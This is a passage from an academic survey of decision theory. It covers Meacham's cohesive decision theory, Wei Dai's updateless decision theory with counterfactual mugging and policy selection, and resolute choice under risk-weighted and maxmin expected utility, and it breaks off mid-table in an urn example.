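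Using current rather than initial utilities makes a large difference when an agent's tastes change. Hammond's potential addict initially prefers taking the drug and then stopping, so the initial-utilities version requires her to do that. The current-utilities version also requires her to take the drug, but by the second choice point she prefers to continue, and the rule now ranks strategies by that preference. She becomes addicted, as the naive chooser did. Meacham gives up protection against changes of taste to get a rule of the standard form, but he keeps protection against the problems in this section, where utilities stay the same.

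He also sketches a version that coordinates the acts of different people. A global comprehensive strategy, or GCS, pairs every possible agent with a comprehensive strategy. Its value is

GCoEU(GCS) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) Σⱼ oupᵢ(wⱼ : GCS) · u(wⱼ)

where each oupᵢ is a candidate for the objectively correct credences to have before any evidence. Each agent does her part in the global strategy with the highest value. The advisors in their cubicles could use this rule, because they all want what is best for Eve, and a global strategy in which only finitely many of them take a piece would keep her in the Garden.

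The rule is less useful to people with conflicting aims, because u is the chooser's own utility function. Suppose two people would both do well if they cooperated, but each does best by cheating while the other cooperates. Each ranks highest the global strategy in which she cheats and the other cooperates. If each does her part in her own favourite strategy, both cheat.

### What counts as an initial credence

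All of these formulas depend on what the initial credences are, and Meacham considers three readings.

- They could be the credences the agent actually had first. He finds this uncomfortable, because it seems arbitrary to pick her first credences over, say, her last.
- They could be her ur-prior, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. He finds this more attractive. Objective Bayesians think everyone has the same ur-prior, while subjective Bayesians allow people to have different ones.
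- They could be the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation, a suggestion he credits to Dennis Whitcomb. Cohesive decision theory would then say what an ideal observer would have the agent do. The initial utilities could be the ideal subject's as well.

An agent's actual first credences might be foolish, and the rule would then bind her to them for life. The other two readings avoid this by using the credences she ought to have had or those someone better placed would have had, but they make the rule's advice harder to work out. Several people also asked Meacham why initial credences should govern a present choice at all, and he replied that this complaint is hard to state without begging the question.

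### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Evidential decision theorists tend to end up richer than causal decision theorists in Newcomb's problem, so they ask them, in a phrase from Gibbard and Harper, "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" The usual answer is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Meacham thinks this shows only that causal decision theory is consistent. A better answer would show that evidential decision theory makes people poor too.

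Gibbard and Harper's case does this by making both boxes transparent. If the agent sees $1,000,000 in the first box, she can take only that box and get $1,000,000, or take both and get $1,001,000. If she sees that the first box is empty, she can take only that box and get nothing, or take both and get $1,000. She already knows what is in the boxes, so her choice gives her no evidence about their contents, and she should take both even according to evidential decision theory. The predictor foresees this and leaves the first box empty.

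What she usually gets depends on her whole strategy:

| If the first box is full | If the first box is empty | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the first | Take only the first | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 |
| Take only the first | Take both | $1,000 |
| Take both | Take only the first | Cannot play |

Either forecast about the agent in the third row would come true, so the predictor decides what she does, and Meacham assumes that the predictor is stingy. The agent in the last row would falsify any forecast, so the rules of the game exclude her.

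Evidential cohesive decision theory recommends the strategy in the top row. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, that strategy is worth 990,000 and always taking both boxes is worth 11,000, the same as the two acts in the ordinary version. But someone who follows the strategy must take only the first box even when she can see that it is empty, and so gives up $1,000. At 99% accuracy, this happens to one such person in a hundred. Meacham counts the advice to take one box here among his rule's counterintuitive consequences.

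The cohesive rule does not lead every evidential agent to the million. If her initial credences already make her certain that the first box is empty, then every strategy of taking it alone is worth nothing, and she takes both. Meacham replies that the "why ain'cha rich" argument has no force here, because it works against a theory whose followers expect in advance to get rich by acting one way and then act another way. This agent never expected to get rich by taking one box.

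The causal version's advice depends on when the predictor makes the forecast. If the forecast comes after the agent's starting point, adopting a one-box strategy can cause the predictor to put the million in the box. But Meacham notes that nothing the agent does can influence a forecast made before she is born. Even a causal decision theorist who can perform binding acts would then take both boxes and get $1,000. If initial credences are the agent's actual first ones, causal cohesive decision theory gives the same advice for the same reason. Meacham's claim that his rules escape the "why ain'cha rich" argument is therefore safe only for the evidential version.

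The ur-prior reading might rescue the causal version, since an agent with no evidence does not know whether the predictor has already made the forecast. Greene examines this possibility with a prediction that takes place at noon on July 1, 2017. Let *q* be the ur-prior probability that the agent is located before that moment, and suppose the predictor is practically perfect. If the forecast is still to come, the one-box strategy gains her $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $999,000. If the predictor has already made it, the strategy loses her $1,000. It is therefore better when

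999,000*q* > 1,000(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* > 0.001.

But nobody knows how to set *q*. Greene thinks it is vague, or impossible to specify, what an agent with no evidence should believe about her location in time. Even if *q* had a definite value, the advice would depend on details that seem irrelevant, such as how early the forecast falls in the range of dates when the agent might exist.

Greene still prefers the causal version, because the evidential one seems to go wrong in one problem. Susan enjoys smoking. She believes that smoking is correlated with cancer only because a certain condition tends to cause both. Giving up would be evidence that she doesn't have the condition, but it wouldn't prevent cancer. In Greene's view, the evidential version implies that she should not smoke, and she would lose a pleasure for nothing. The causal version permits her to smoke, because a plan to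 abstain cannot remove the condition either. So each version has an awkward case, and Meacham's formula does not decide between them, because it leaves open how to read the colon.

### Betting on the Yankees

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions, and that evidential decision theory breaks this rule. Meacham takes from his work a case in which evidential decision theorists do worse than causal ones. The Yankees and the Red Sox are about to play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. The agent must bet a small amount on every game:

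| Bet | Yankees win (0.9) | Red Sox win (0.1) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win or lose it. Whichever she hears, an evidential decision theorist bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet on them costs $1 instead of $2. Over ten bets, she can expect to lose $7. According to Meacham, a causal decision theorist ignores the predictor, whose announcements have no effect on the games. She bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to win $7.

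Under both the causal and evidential versions of cohesive decision theory, she should bet on the Yankees whatever she hears. Before any announcement, her strategy neither influences the games nor gives her evidence about them. She can't follow a strategy of changing her bet with the announcement. If she bet on the Red Sox on hearing "win" and on the Yankees on hearing "lose", no announcement could be true when the Yankees win. With the opposite strategy, no announcement could be true when the Red Sox win. Her remaining options are to always bet on the Yankees, for an expected gain of $7, or to always bet on the Red Sox, for an expected loss of $7.

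Some critics doubt that the case works against evidential decision theory. *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012) calls the case "subtly incoherent". The causal side of the comparison also looks less secure than Meacham suggests. If the causal bettor expects to bet on the Yankees and hears that she will lose, she can infer that the Red Sox will win, so betting on them looks better. But once she expects to bet on the Red Sox, the same announcement implies that the Yankees will win. Her position is much like that of the man deciding between Damascus and Aleppo. A cohesive bettor avoids this because she ranks her strategies by credences that do not include the announcement.

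If the Binding Principle were true, neither the baseball bets nor the transparent boxes would count against evidential decision theory. An evidential agent with binding acts would commit to the Yankees, or to taking only the first box, before the predictor told or showed her anything. Causal decision theory would still have a problem with forecasts made before the agent's birth. Meacham thinks that without the principle, we should either stop judging theories by how rich their followers get or be dissatisfied with both evidential and causal decision theory. Only the second response favours cohesive decision theory, so someone who never found the "why ain'cha rich" argument persuasive has little reason to be moved by these two cases.

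### Whether a rule recommends itself

Meacham's other test asks whether a decision rule would recommend adopting itself, so it doesn't rely on comparing people's winnings. The test builds on Brian Skyrms's 1982 observation that choosing a decision rule is itself a decision problem. Meacham makes it precise using comprehensive strategies. A rule is self-recommending from a given perspective, meaning a set of credences and utilities, if the strategies its followers might actually carry out are among those it ranks highest.

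Even a good rule will sometimes fail this test for reasons unrelated to its merits. Suppose someone knows that a coin landed heads, but also knows that she will forget this before she can bet. She would do better by always betting on heads than by following any sensible rule with her future credences. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to conditionalise, to keep the same utilities and almost certainly to follow the rule.

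Standard decision theory still fails because its followers sometimes carry out a strategy that it ranks below another. In the transparent-box problem, evidential decision theory ranks always taking one box above the strategy its followers carry out. In Satan's Apple, followers of causal decision theory take every piece, although the theory ranks taking only the first hundred higher. Both theories would pass if we considered only agents with binding acts, but ignoring everyone else would require the Binding Principle.

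Cohesive decision theory does better, because an agent who is sure what her initial credences were, and whose utilities stay fixed, ranks strategies the same way at every point and acts on the one she ranks highest. Satan's Apple is still a problem. Eve can switch strategy at every piece without violating the theory, and end up with a course of action worth −9 by her own initial ranking. To pass the test in this case, she also has to stick with one of the strategies the rule allows.

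Meacham adds a caveat about his first formula. The test evaluates a rule using current credences and utilities, so it presupposes a rule of the standard form. The initial-utilities version does not have that form, because two agents with the same current attitudes could have had different initial ones, and therefore different best strategies. Strictly speaking, then, the test applies only to the current-utilities version.

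Both versions share a weakness that this test cannot detect, because it leaves out agents who expect to break the rule. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. Going and not drinking is better than staying at home, and cohesive decision theory evaluates each strategy on the assumption that she will follow it. It therefore requires her to go, even though she thinks she will probably drink, whereas a sophisticated chooser would stay at home.

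## Updateless decision theory: choosing the policy by the prior

In August 2009, before Meacham's paper came out, Wei Dai posted a similar idea on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had been slow to publish a decision theory of his own, so Dai combined ideas from the discussions there with some new ones in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The name "updateless decision theory" (UDT) came later, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. Like Meacham, Dai has the agent act on the plan with the highest expected utility by her prior. But he treats the agent as a computation, which changes what her plan can affect.

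### Counterfactual mugging

One of Dai's test cases was *Counterfactual Mugging*, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov had posted on the forum five months earlier. Omega, an honest being who reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her Z dollars, but only if she would have paid the $100 on tails. In Nesov's version Z is 10,000. The agent first hears of the game when Omega tells her the coin landed tails, so she has had no chance to commit herself beforehand. She will never meet Omega again.

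Suppose that each dollar is worth one unit of utility and that Omega's predictions are always right. The agent has two policies:

| Policy | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | Z | −100 | 0.5Z − 50 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the prior, paying has an expected value of 0.5Z − 50, so it is better than refusing exactly when Z > 100. With Nesov's stakes, this value is 4,950. An agent who conditionalises on tails gives heads a probability of zero. Paying is then worth −100 and refusing is worth 0, so she refuses however large Z is.

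Omega does not have to be infallible. If its predictions are right with probability *p* whichever policy she has, paying is better by the prior when (2*p* − 1)Z > 100. For a prize of $10,000, any accuracy above 50.5% is enough.

The agent's tastes stay the same and she obeys expected utility theory, so the conflict has a different source than in Hammond's and Allais's examples. The used-car buyer could conditionalise without spoiling her best plan because what she would do after a failed test had no effect on her payoff after a pass. In the mugging, what the agent would do on tails determines her payoff on heads. Evidential decision theory doesn't help her once she has seen the coin, because paying can't be evidence that she will get a prize she already knows she has missed.

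Both standard theories would have her commit to paying if she could do so early enough. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains how early. A causal decision theorist would commit before Omega scans her mind to make its prediction, because the commitment would then influence the scan. After the scan she would refuse, even if she had not yet heard how the coin landed. An evidential decision theorist would commit at any time before she learned the result, if she took her choice as evidence of what Omega had predicted. The entry adds that either might still pay after hearing "tails" if she thought she could be the simulated agent inside Omega's prediction, since her answer might then earn the prize for the real agent.

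LessWrong calls both theories dynamically inconsistent for this reason, but that doesn't follow on McClennen's definitions. Sylvester Kollin, a critic of UDT, remarked in reply to a similar claim that a sophisticated chooser would refuse to pay and still be dynamically consistent. Such a chooser foresees that she will refuse, so she never plans to pay, but she does worse than if she had settled the whole plan at the start.

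A comment on Nesov's puzzle describes a more ordinary case. While a man is out, his neighbour buys him one of the last two $100 tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, and it loses. Many people would say the man should repay the $100, but other commenters noticed that he also has a friendship to look after. It is also unclear whether the neighbour would have kept the prize from someone who wouldn't have repaid him. Nesov's puzzle excludes friendship and stipulates that the prize depends on willingness to pay, so the neighbour's claim to repayment is weak evidence that one should pay Omega.

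Threats are closer in structure to the puzzle. Suppose Alice says she will take revenge if Bob steals from her. She would lose 10 from the theft and another 30 from taking revenge. If Bob has a 90% chance of stealing from her if she would let it go, and a 10% chance if she would take revenge, then by the prior her expected loss is 9 if she would let it go and 0.1 × 40 = 4 if she would take revenge. Once he has stolen, revenge only adds to her losses. Carrying out the threat is therefore irrational according to standard game theory, but UDT requires it.

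### A decision as the output of a program

Dai asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. It receives an input X, containing all of the AI's memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y, its decision. According to LessWrong, the interest in AI arises because a system whose earlier and later choices conflict has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with that input receives Y. Dai calls the effects on those programs "computational consequences". The choice of Y also affects any program that contains a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S. Dai calls this wider class of effects "logical consequences". For example, two calculators of different makes must show the same answer to 17 × 23, although neither influences the other.

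He then treats the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The AI may not know which program that is, so it has a list of programs it cares about. Let E be one complete way in which they might all run, and U(E) the utility of their running that way. The AI uses a "mathematical intuition" to assign M(X, Y, E), the probability of E if S returns Y on input X. It then chooses the output with the highest value of

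Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E).

In the simplest case, the AI's preferences about each program don't depend on what happens in the others. Dai can then represent those preferences by a probability for each program and a utility for each way it might run. These probabilities serve as the prior.

For the mugging, he writes a short program with one run for each side of the coin, swapping heads and tails from Nesov's version. The AI starts with $100. On tails, the program calls S and takes the $100 if S pays. On heads, it calls a routine that predicts whether S would pay on tails, and adds $10,000 if the prediction is yes. If the prediction is accurate, paying leaves the AI with $0 in one run and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 in both. When S receives the input "tails", it still includes the heads run in its calculation, because that run also depends on its output.

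The AI can ignore a program only if the program never calls S with input X and does not otherwise logically depend on the output. In everyday problems, ignoring these programs gives the same choices as conditionalising. After the car passes its test, an updateless buyer values buying at 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 2. A buyer who conditionalises divides this by the 0.5 probability of a pass and gets 4. Walking away is worth 0 to both, so both buy.

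Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one by one, and before each draw the AI states the probability that the ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. Its best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left. After one red ball is drawn, it states 4/9, the same probability that an agent who conditionalised would state. "Updateless" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since the agent still uses what it observes to decide what to do.

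### From single outputs to a whole policy

Dai's first version, now known as UDT 1.0, evaluates the possible outputs for the input it has received. In February 2010, he published a counterexample to his earlier assumption that choosing each output well would produce the best overall policy.

Omega has copied an agent and given the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Without communicating, each must choose A or B. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. If the first copy thinks the second will make the same choice as it does, whichever that is, it expects nothing either way. If it thinks the second will make the opposite choice, it expects $10 either way. In both cases A and B look equally good, so it might as well choose A. But the second copy reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

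The repaired version, UDT 1.1, sets the input aside and compares all the ways of mapping inputs to outputs:

| Output for copy 1 | Output for copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two maps are tied for best, but the copies run the same code and so break the tie in the same way. If they settle on the third row, copy 1 looks up its number and chooses A, and copy 2 chooses B. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule formally. For each map *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent calculates

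EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E),

where M(f, E) is now the probability of E if the algorithm implements *f*. It finds the best map, f\*, and returns f\*(X). The input plays no part until this last step. As McAllister remarks, an agent that remembers f\* never has to calculate another expected utility.

The problem can also arise between two possible situations of a single agent. In LessWrong's example, someone shows the agent the result of a coin toss and offers it $10 or $20. They also simulate what it would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent assigns probability *q* to choosing $10 in the other case, and treats that as independent of its present choice. The expected value of taking $10 is then 10*q* and that of taking $20 is 20(1 − *q*), so it takes $10 whenever *q* is above 2/3. Its expectation that it would choose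 $10 can therefore be self-fulfilling. UDT 1.1 compares whole maps from coin results to choices, and always takes $20.

A defender of UDT 1.0 could give the copies a mathematical intuition under which copy 1 expects to win with A and copy 2 expects to win with B. The copies would then get the money, but only because someone had already solved the problem for them, whereas agents using UDT 1.1 solve it themselves.

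The repair works only for agents with the same code and preferences. Dai suspected there might be no general way to derive a fair result for agents who differ, since even copies with identical aims could reason about their logical connections and still fail to coordinate. Meacham's global strategies have a similar limitation when people's aims conflict.

### Comparison with the cohesive rule

UDT 1.1 and cohesive decision theory have nearly the same structure:

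| | Cohesive decision theory | UDT 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent ranks | Maps from decision problems to acts | Maps from inputs to outputs |
| Probabilities | Her initial credences | A prior over programs |
| What she maximises | Expected utility | Expected utility |
| How she works out a map's consequences | By conditioning or imaging on the claim that she follows it | By asking what would happen if her algorithm implemented it |

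If the two start from the same prior, the important difference is in the last row, where Omega scanned the agent before the time of her initial credences. Under causal cohesive decision theory, nothing she does can affect the scan, so a policy of paying costs her $50 on average and gains her nothing, and she refuses. Under UDT, she pays. To predict her, Omega has to run her algorithm or something that reliably matches it, and the result depends on what her algorithm returns, no matter when Omega did the calculation. The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem when the forecast was made before the agent was born, so she takes one box under UDT and both under causal cohesive decision theory.

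Under the evidential version of the cohesive rule, the agent also pays, provided her initial credences treat a policy of paying as evidence that Omega will predict it. This version can differ from UDT when a correlation does not depend on the agent's reasoning. Greene thinks it would make Susan give up smoking in his smoking case. But the condition that causes cancer does not compute her decision algorithm, so she can keep smoking if she considers only what depends on the algorithm's output.

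That verdict assumes a particular account of dependence. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* notes that the agent could instead use ordinary conditional probability to ask how likely each outcome is given that her algorithm implements a certain map. The post calls the two versions updateless causal and updateless evidential decision theory. It treats the causal version as standard, but mentions that Dai seems to have started with something evidential. It also describes the Troll Bridge puzzle as a logical counterpart of the smoking case, so moving to algorithms may not end the dispute between causal and evidential theorists. Dai said in 2023 that he had leaned towards the evidential side and Yudkowsky towards the causal one, but that he was now confused about the question.

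Kollin raised Meacham's rule in a discussion with Dai that year, matching the causal version to "updateless CDT" (causal decision theory) and the evidential version to "updateless EDT" (evidential decision theory). Kollin thought that a third version, based on Wolfgang Spohn's account of causal decision theory, would correspond to UDT with logical dependence. Dai agreed that Meacham's rule seemed equivalent to updateless EDT or CDT. Another participant then called the rule "basically original UDT", and Dai replied that it lacked UDT's treatment of the agent as an algorithm.

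They also disagreed about how new UDT was. Kollin pointed out that philosophers had been discussing resolute choice since 1990, although it is much more permissive than a rule that maximises expected utility from the prior. Dai answered that earlier academic work contained only parts of UDT, and that he knew of none that combined them. Both points seem fair. Meacham independently arrived at the idea of ranking plans by a prior, but his formulas don't represent dependence through a computation.

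This addition does not answer people who reject the choices both theories recommend. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT that also recommends taking one box when both are transparent. *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that taking both boxes is the rational choice in that case, because it guarantees the agent $1,000 more.

### What the proposal leaves open

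UDT needs a prior, but Dai does not say which one. A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* shows that the choice of prior can change what the agent should do. The commenter imagines a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise Omega. By the prior, paying has an expected value of $4,950(1 − *p*) and refusing has an expected value of $10,000*p*, so she should pay only if *p* is below about 0.33. The same threshold applies even after she meets Omega, because an updateless agent still has to count the possibility of meeting No-mega, which an agent who updated could now ignore.

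Dai's suggested default makes the choice of prior harder. He proposes that the AI should have preferences about every mathematical structure, since all of them might physically exist, as the physicist Max Tegmark hypothesises, but he gives no rule for weighting them. He treats the weights as part of the AI's preferences, so it is unclear whether they ought to match any fact. Meacham could at least appeal to the credences an agent ought to have without evidence, if there are such credences.

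The "mathematical intuition" is also a placeholder. Dai calls reasoning under mathematical uncertainty an open problem and adopts expected utility for it only provisionally. The problem is hard partly because the agent has to predict its own behaviour while deciding how to behave. It can't look up its output, because it is still working it out, but it does know something about itself, much as people know that they are unlikely to walk into a wall.

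The other difficulty is that a deterministic algorithm has only one possible output for a given input. Asking what would happen if it returned anything else means supposing something mathematically false, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such suppositions "counterpossibles". They argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environment needs an account of them, and they examine two approaches, one based on graphical models and the other on proof search.

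It is also unclear whether an updateless agent should disregard what it learns about mathematics. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of π and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. Before calculating the digit, the agent thinks odd and even are equally likely, so the earlier argument for paying applies. Once it calculates that the digit is odd, the world in which Omega would have paid is mathematically impossible, whereas the coin could have landed the other way. *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* cites a 2023 draft by Martín Soto on the apparent impossibility of treating such worlds as real in order to be updateless about logic.

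Finally, the AI's utility function is fixed in its code, which resembles Meacham's version with initial utilities. This leaves out agents whose tastes change, such as Hammond's potential addict, and agents whose values shift as they learn which person or copy they are. Applying the theory to a human being would first require translating her preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs, which Dai lists as a second major open problem.

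A comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests instead that the AI do whatever its creator would have written for its present input in an enormous table of instructions, so the creator supplies both the prior and the utilities. One commenter jokingly called this "pass the buck" decision theory in reply, and the creator would still need a way to fill in the table.

### Dai's later doubts

By 2023, Dai was "really not sure" that UDT was on the right track. He thought its main lesson might be that decision theory is more puzzling than people had realised. Kollin had suggested that philosophers ignored UDT because nobody had stated it rigorously enough. Dai accepted that nobody had found a rigorous version without serious open problems, and he described UDT as a promising direction for research but not yet a good theory.

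Others remain more confident in the general approach. *coherent care* argues against theories that naively update on every observation, though it allows some kinds of updating and does not claim that UDT is perfect. Someone who accepts this argument may still have no satisfactory way to calculate a policy's consequences.

Kollin had seen no good argument for paying in the mugging. Dai said he was unsure whether he himself would pay, but was more certain that people should build AIs that do. Kollin replied that there are three separate questions here, which probably have different answers: whether it is rational to be updateless, whether people should build updateless AIs, and whether advanced AIs will choose to become updateless.

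## Which rankings of plans each view allows

Kollin contrasts the theories mainly by how they allow an agent to rank her plans. Posting on LessWrong as SMK, he wrote that resolute choice is "much more permissive" than cohesive decision theory or updatelessness, and that it recommends nothing close to maximising expected utility from a prior. In his summary, resolute choice imposes two conditions from McClennen. Under normal-form/extensive-form coincidence (NEC), what the agent prefers ex ante in a problem with several steps must match what she prefers in its normalised version. Under dynamic consistency (DC), her favourite plan must not change as she moves through the problem.

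Kollin also notes that McClennen's resolve can be read either as internal commitment or as sensitivity to what came earlier. Neither reading determines which plan is best, so the claim about permissiveness holds for both.

### Building a resolute agent from any ranking

The claim is easy to prove. Take any rule at all for picking acceptable plans from the normalised version of a problem, provided it always picks at least one. Then construct an agent as follows:

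- At the start of a tree, she accepts exactly the plans that the rule picks in the normalised version. This fixes D(S).
- At each later choice point n that some accepted plan can still reach, she accepts exactly the continuations of accepted plans, so D(S(n)) = D(S)(n).
- At any other choice point, she accepts whatever she likes.

She satisfies NEC because of how she chooses at the start. She satisfies the inclusion half of DC because every continuation she accepts at n continues a plan she accepted at the start. She also satisfies the exclusion half, because if she had accepted a plan at the start, she would not reject its continuation at n.

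The proof doesn't use probabilities, utilities or outcomes. An agent could therefore rank plans by how much money she expects to lose, with the largest expected loss at the top, and still be resolute. She also satisfies all four of McClennen's conditions, because the plan with the lowest expected value also has the lowest expected value in each of its parts, so she never wants to depart from it.

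One could reply that she does maximise expected utility, because she likes losing money. This reply is fair if utilities only record what a person prefers. Cohesive decision theory excludes her only if something other than her choices determines her utilities, such as what is good for her.

Simple reduction (SR), McClennen's requirement that an agent judge plans by their prospects, rules out some odd rankings, such as alphabetical order by name. An agent who ranks plans this way can satisfy NEC and DC, but she violates SR because she accepts one plan and rejects another that has a different name but the same chances of the same outcomes.

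But SR does not bring back expected utility. It lets the agent value prospects by any function V of their outcomes and probabilities, whereas expected utility also requires

V(½g + ½h) = ½V(g) + ½V(h)

for any prospects g and h, and likewise for other mixtures. SR treats a coin toss between g and h as a single prospect with the combined probabilities. It doesn't say how the value of that prospect depends on the values of g and h.

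### A coin toss followed by a gamble

A small decision tree shows how much freedom this leaves. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent gets $100. If it lands tails, she chooses between s dollars for sure and a fair gamble between $100 and nothing, where s is somewhere between 0 and 100. Her utility is linear in money, with one unit per dollar. She has two plans:

| Plan | Chance of $100 | Chance of s | Chance of $0 | Expected utility |
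|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 50 + s/2 |
| Gamble | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 75 |

Gambling has the higher expected utility when 75 > 50 + s/2, that is, when s < 50. If she waits until the coin has landed tails and judges her options afresh, she compares s with the gamble's expected value of 50 and reaches the same verdict, so she needs no resolve to follow her best plan.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility gives different results. It starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For a prospect that gives y with probability *p* and otherwise gives the smaller amount x, the value is

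u(x) + r(p) · [u(y) − u(x)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious and gives a half chance of an improvement a weight of only a quarter. With this function, the two plans are worth

Play safe: s + 0.25 × (100 − s) = 25 + 0.75s

Gamble: 0 + 0.5625 × 100 = 56.25

Ex ante, she prefers to gamble when s is below about 41.7. After tails, however, the gamble judged de novo is worth only 0.25 × 100 = 25, so she prefers to gamble only when s is below 25. The verdicts for different values of s are:

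| Sure amount s | Expected utility, ex ante and de novo | Risk-weighted, ex ante | Risk-weighted, de novo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| 25 to 41.7 | Gamble | Gamble | Play safe |
| 41.7 to 50 | Gamble | Play safe | Play safe |
| Above 50 | Play safe | Play safe | Play safe |

Suppose s is 30. A resolute agent with risk-weighted preferences gambles, although she would take the $30 if she faced the choice with no history. A sophisticated agent with the same preferences foresees that she would take the $30, so she expects to end up following the safe plan, which she values at 47.5, rather than the gambling plan, which she values at 56.25. She would pay up to $8.75 before the toss to have someone make her gamble. In this case the resolute agent does what the prior-based rule requires, although her ranking of the plans differs from the rule's.

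If s is 45, the two views disagree. The resolute agent values the safe plan at 58.75 and gambling at 56.25, so she plans to play safe and does so. Cohesive decision theory, with the same probabilities and utilities, requires her to gamble, because gambling has an expected utility of 75 and the safe plan has one of 72.5. She hasn't broken a plan or changed her mind, and NEC, DC and SR give no ground for criticising her.

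More extreme rankings also satisfy these conditions. An agent who ranks plans by their worst outcome plays safe whenever s is above zero. One who ranks them by their chance of paying the full $100 gambles whenever s is below 100. The agent who minimises expected utility gambles only when s is above 50.

### What expected utility rules out

Cohesive decision theory still allows caution. The cutoff of 50 comes partly from the assumption that utility is linear in money. If the agent's utility is the square root of the amount, the gamble has an expected utility of 5 after tails, so she prefers any sure amount above $25 to it. Someone who saw her take a sure $45 over the gamble could not tell whether she was maximising expected utility with that utility function or following the risk-weighted rule.

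The difference shows up when the coin changes. Let *h* be the chance of heads. For anyone who maximises expected utility, both plans share the same heads branch, so it cancels out and the cutoff stays the same whatever *h* is. For the agent with r(p) = p² and linear utility, gambling is better ex ante when

s < 100 × (1 + 3h) / (4 + 4h).

The cutoff is 25 when heads is impossible, about 41.7 for a fair coin and about 48.7 when heads has a 90% chance. She therefore plans to take more risk on tails when she was more likely to win $100 without having to choose. No utility function produces this pattern if she maximises expected utility. The prior-based theories allow many attitudes to risk, but they don't allow her plan for tails to depend on how likely heads was.

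The later choice can also be bolder than the plan. Siniscalchi's *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (2010) uses squared probabilities in a version of Allais's problem, where the agent plans to take the sure million but prefers to gamble once she has to choose. So a resolute agent may have to be bolder than her de novo preference in one tree and more cautious in another.

### When the chances are unknown

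So far the agent has known all the probabilities. Suppose instead that she knows only that the gamble after tails pays $100 with some chance *q* between 0.3 and 0.7. The safe plan is still worth 50 + s/2. The gambling plan is worth 50 + 50*q*, which is between 65 and 85.

A prior-based rule needs a single number for *q*. If she is unsure what her initial credence was, Meacham's formula, which is based on current attitudes, averages over the possible values. If she has credence 0.5 that it was 0.3 and 0.5 that it was 0.7, gambling is worth 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 85 = 75, and the cutoff is again 50.

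Resolute choice allows her to keep the whole range. One rule that does so is maxmin expected utility, which Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, defines by a set of priors C and a utility function u. A plan f is at least as good as g if and only if

min over p in C of Σ p(state) · u(f(state)) ≥ min over p in C of Σ p(state) · u(g(state)).

She judges each plan by its lowest expected utility across the set. The gambling plan scores 65, so she gambles only when 65 > 50 + s/2, which means s is below 30. When s is between 30 and 50, she plays safe, while the averaging agent gambles.

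SR doesn't quite cover this case, because it refers to a list of outcomes with definite probabilities. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson use a version without probabilities, called "Reduction". It requires preferences over plans to match preferences over the one-step acts that give the same outcome however the uncertainty turns out. The maxmin agent satisfies Reduction too.

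In this tree she needs no resolve to keep to her plan. Judged de novo after tails, the gamble is worth at least 30, so the cutoff is the same. The two verdicts agree because the coin's probability is fixed, and the worst case for the whole plan combines the $100 on heads with the worst case after tails:

min (50 + 50q) = 50 + ½ × min 100q.

More generally, the verdicts agree if her set of priors is "rectangular", meaning roughly that any probability she allows for reaching a branch can be combined with any probabilities she allows within that branch.

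The set need not have this shape. Siniscalchi describes an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the other 60 are blue or green in an unknown mix. An agent can take a safe option or keep the right to bet. If she keeps it and the ball is not green, she learns this and then bets on amber or blue. In one version, green pays 1 whatever she does:

| Plan | Amber | Blue | Green | Worst case at the start | Worst case after "not green" |
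|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | No choice left |
| Keep the right, bet on amber | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Keep the right, bet on blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |

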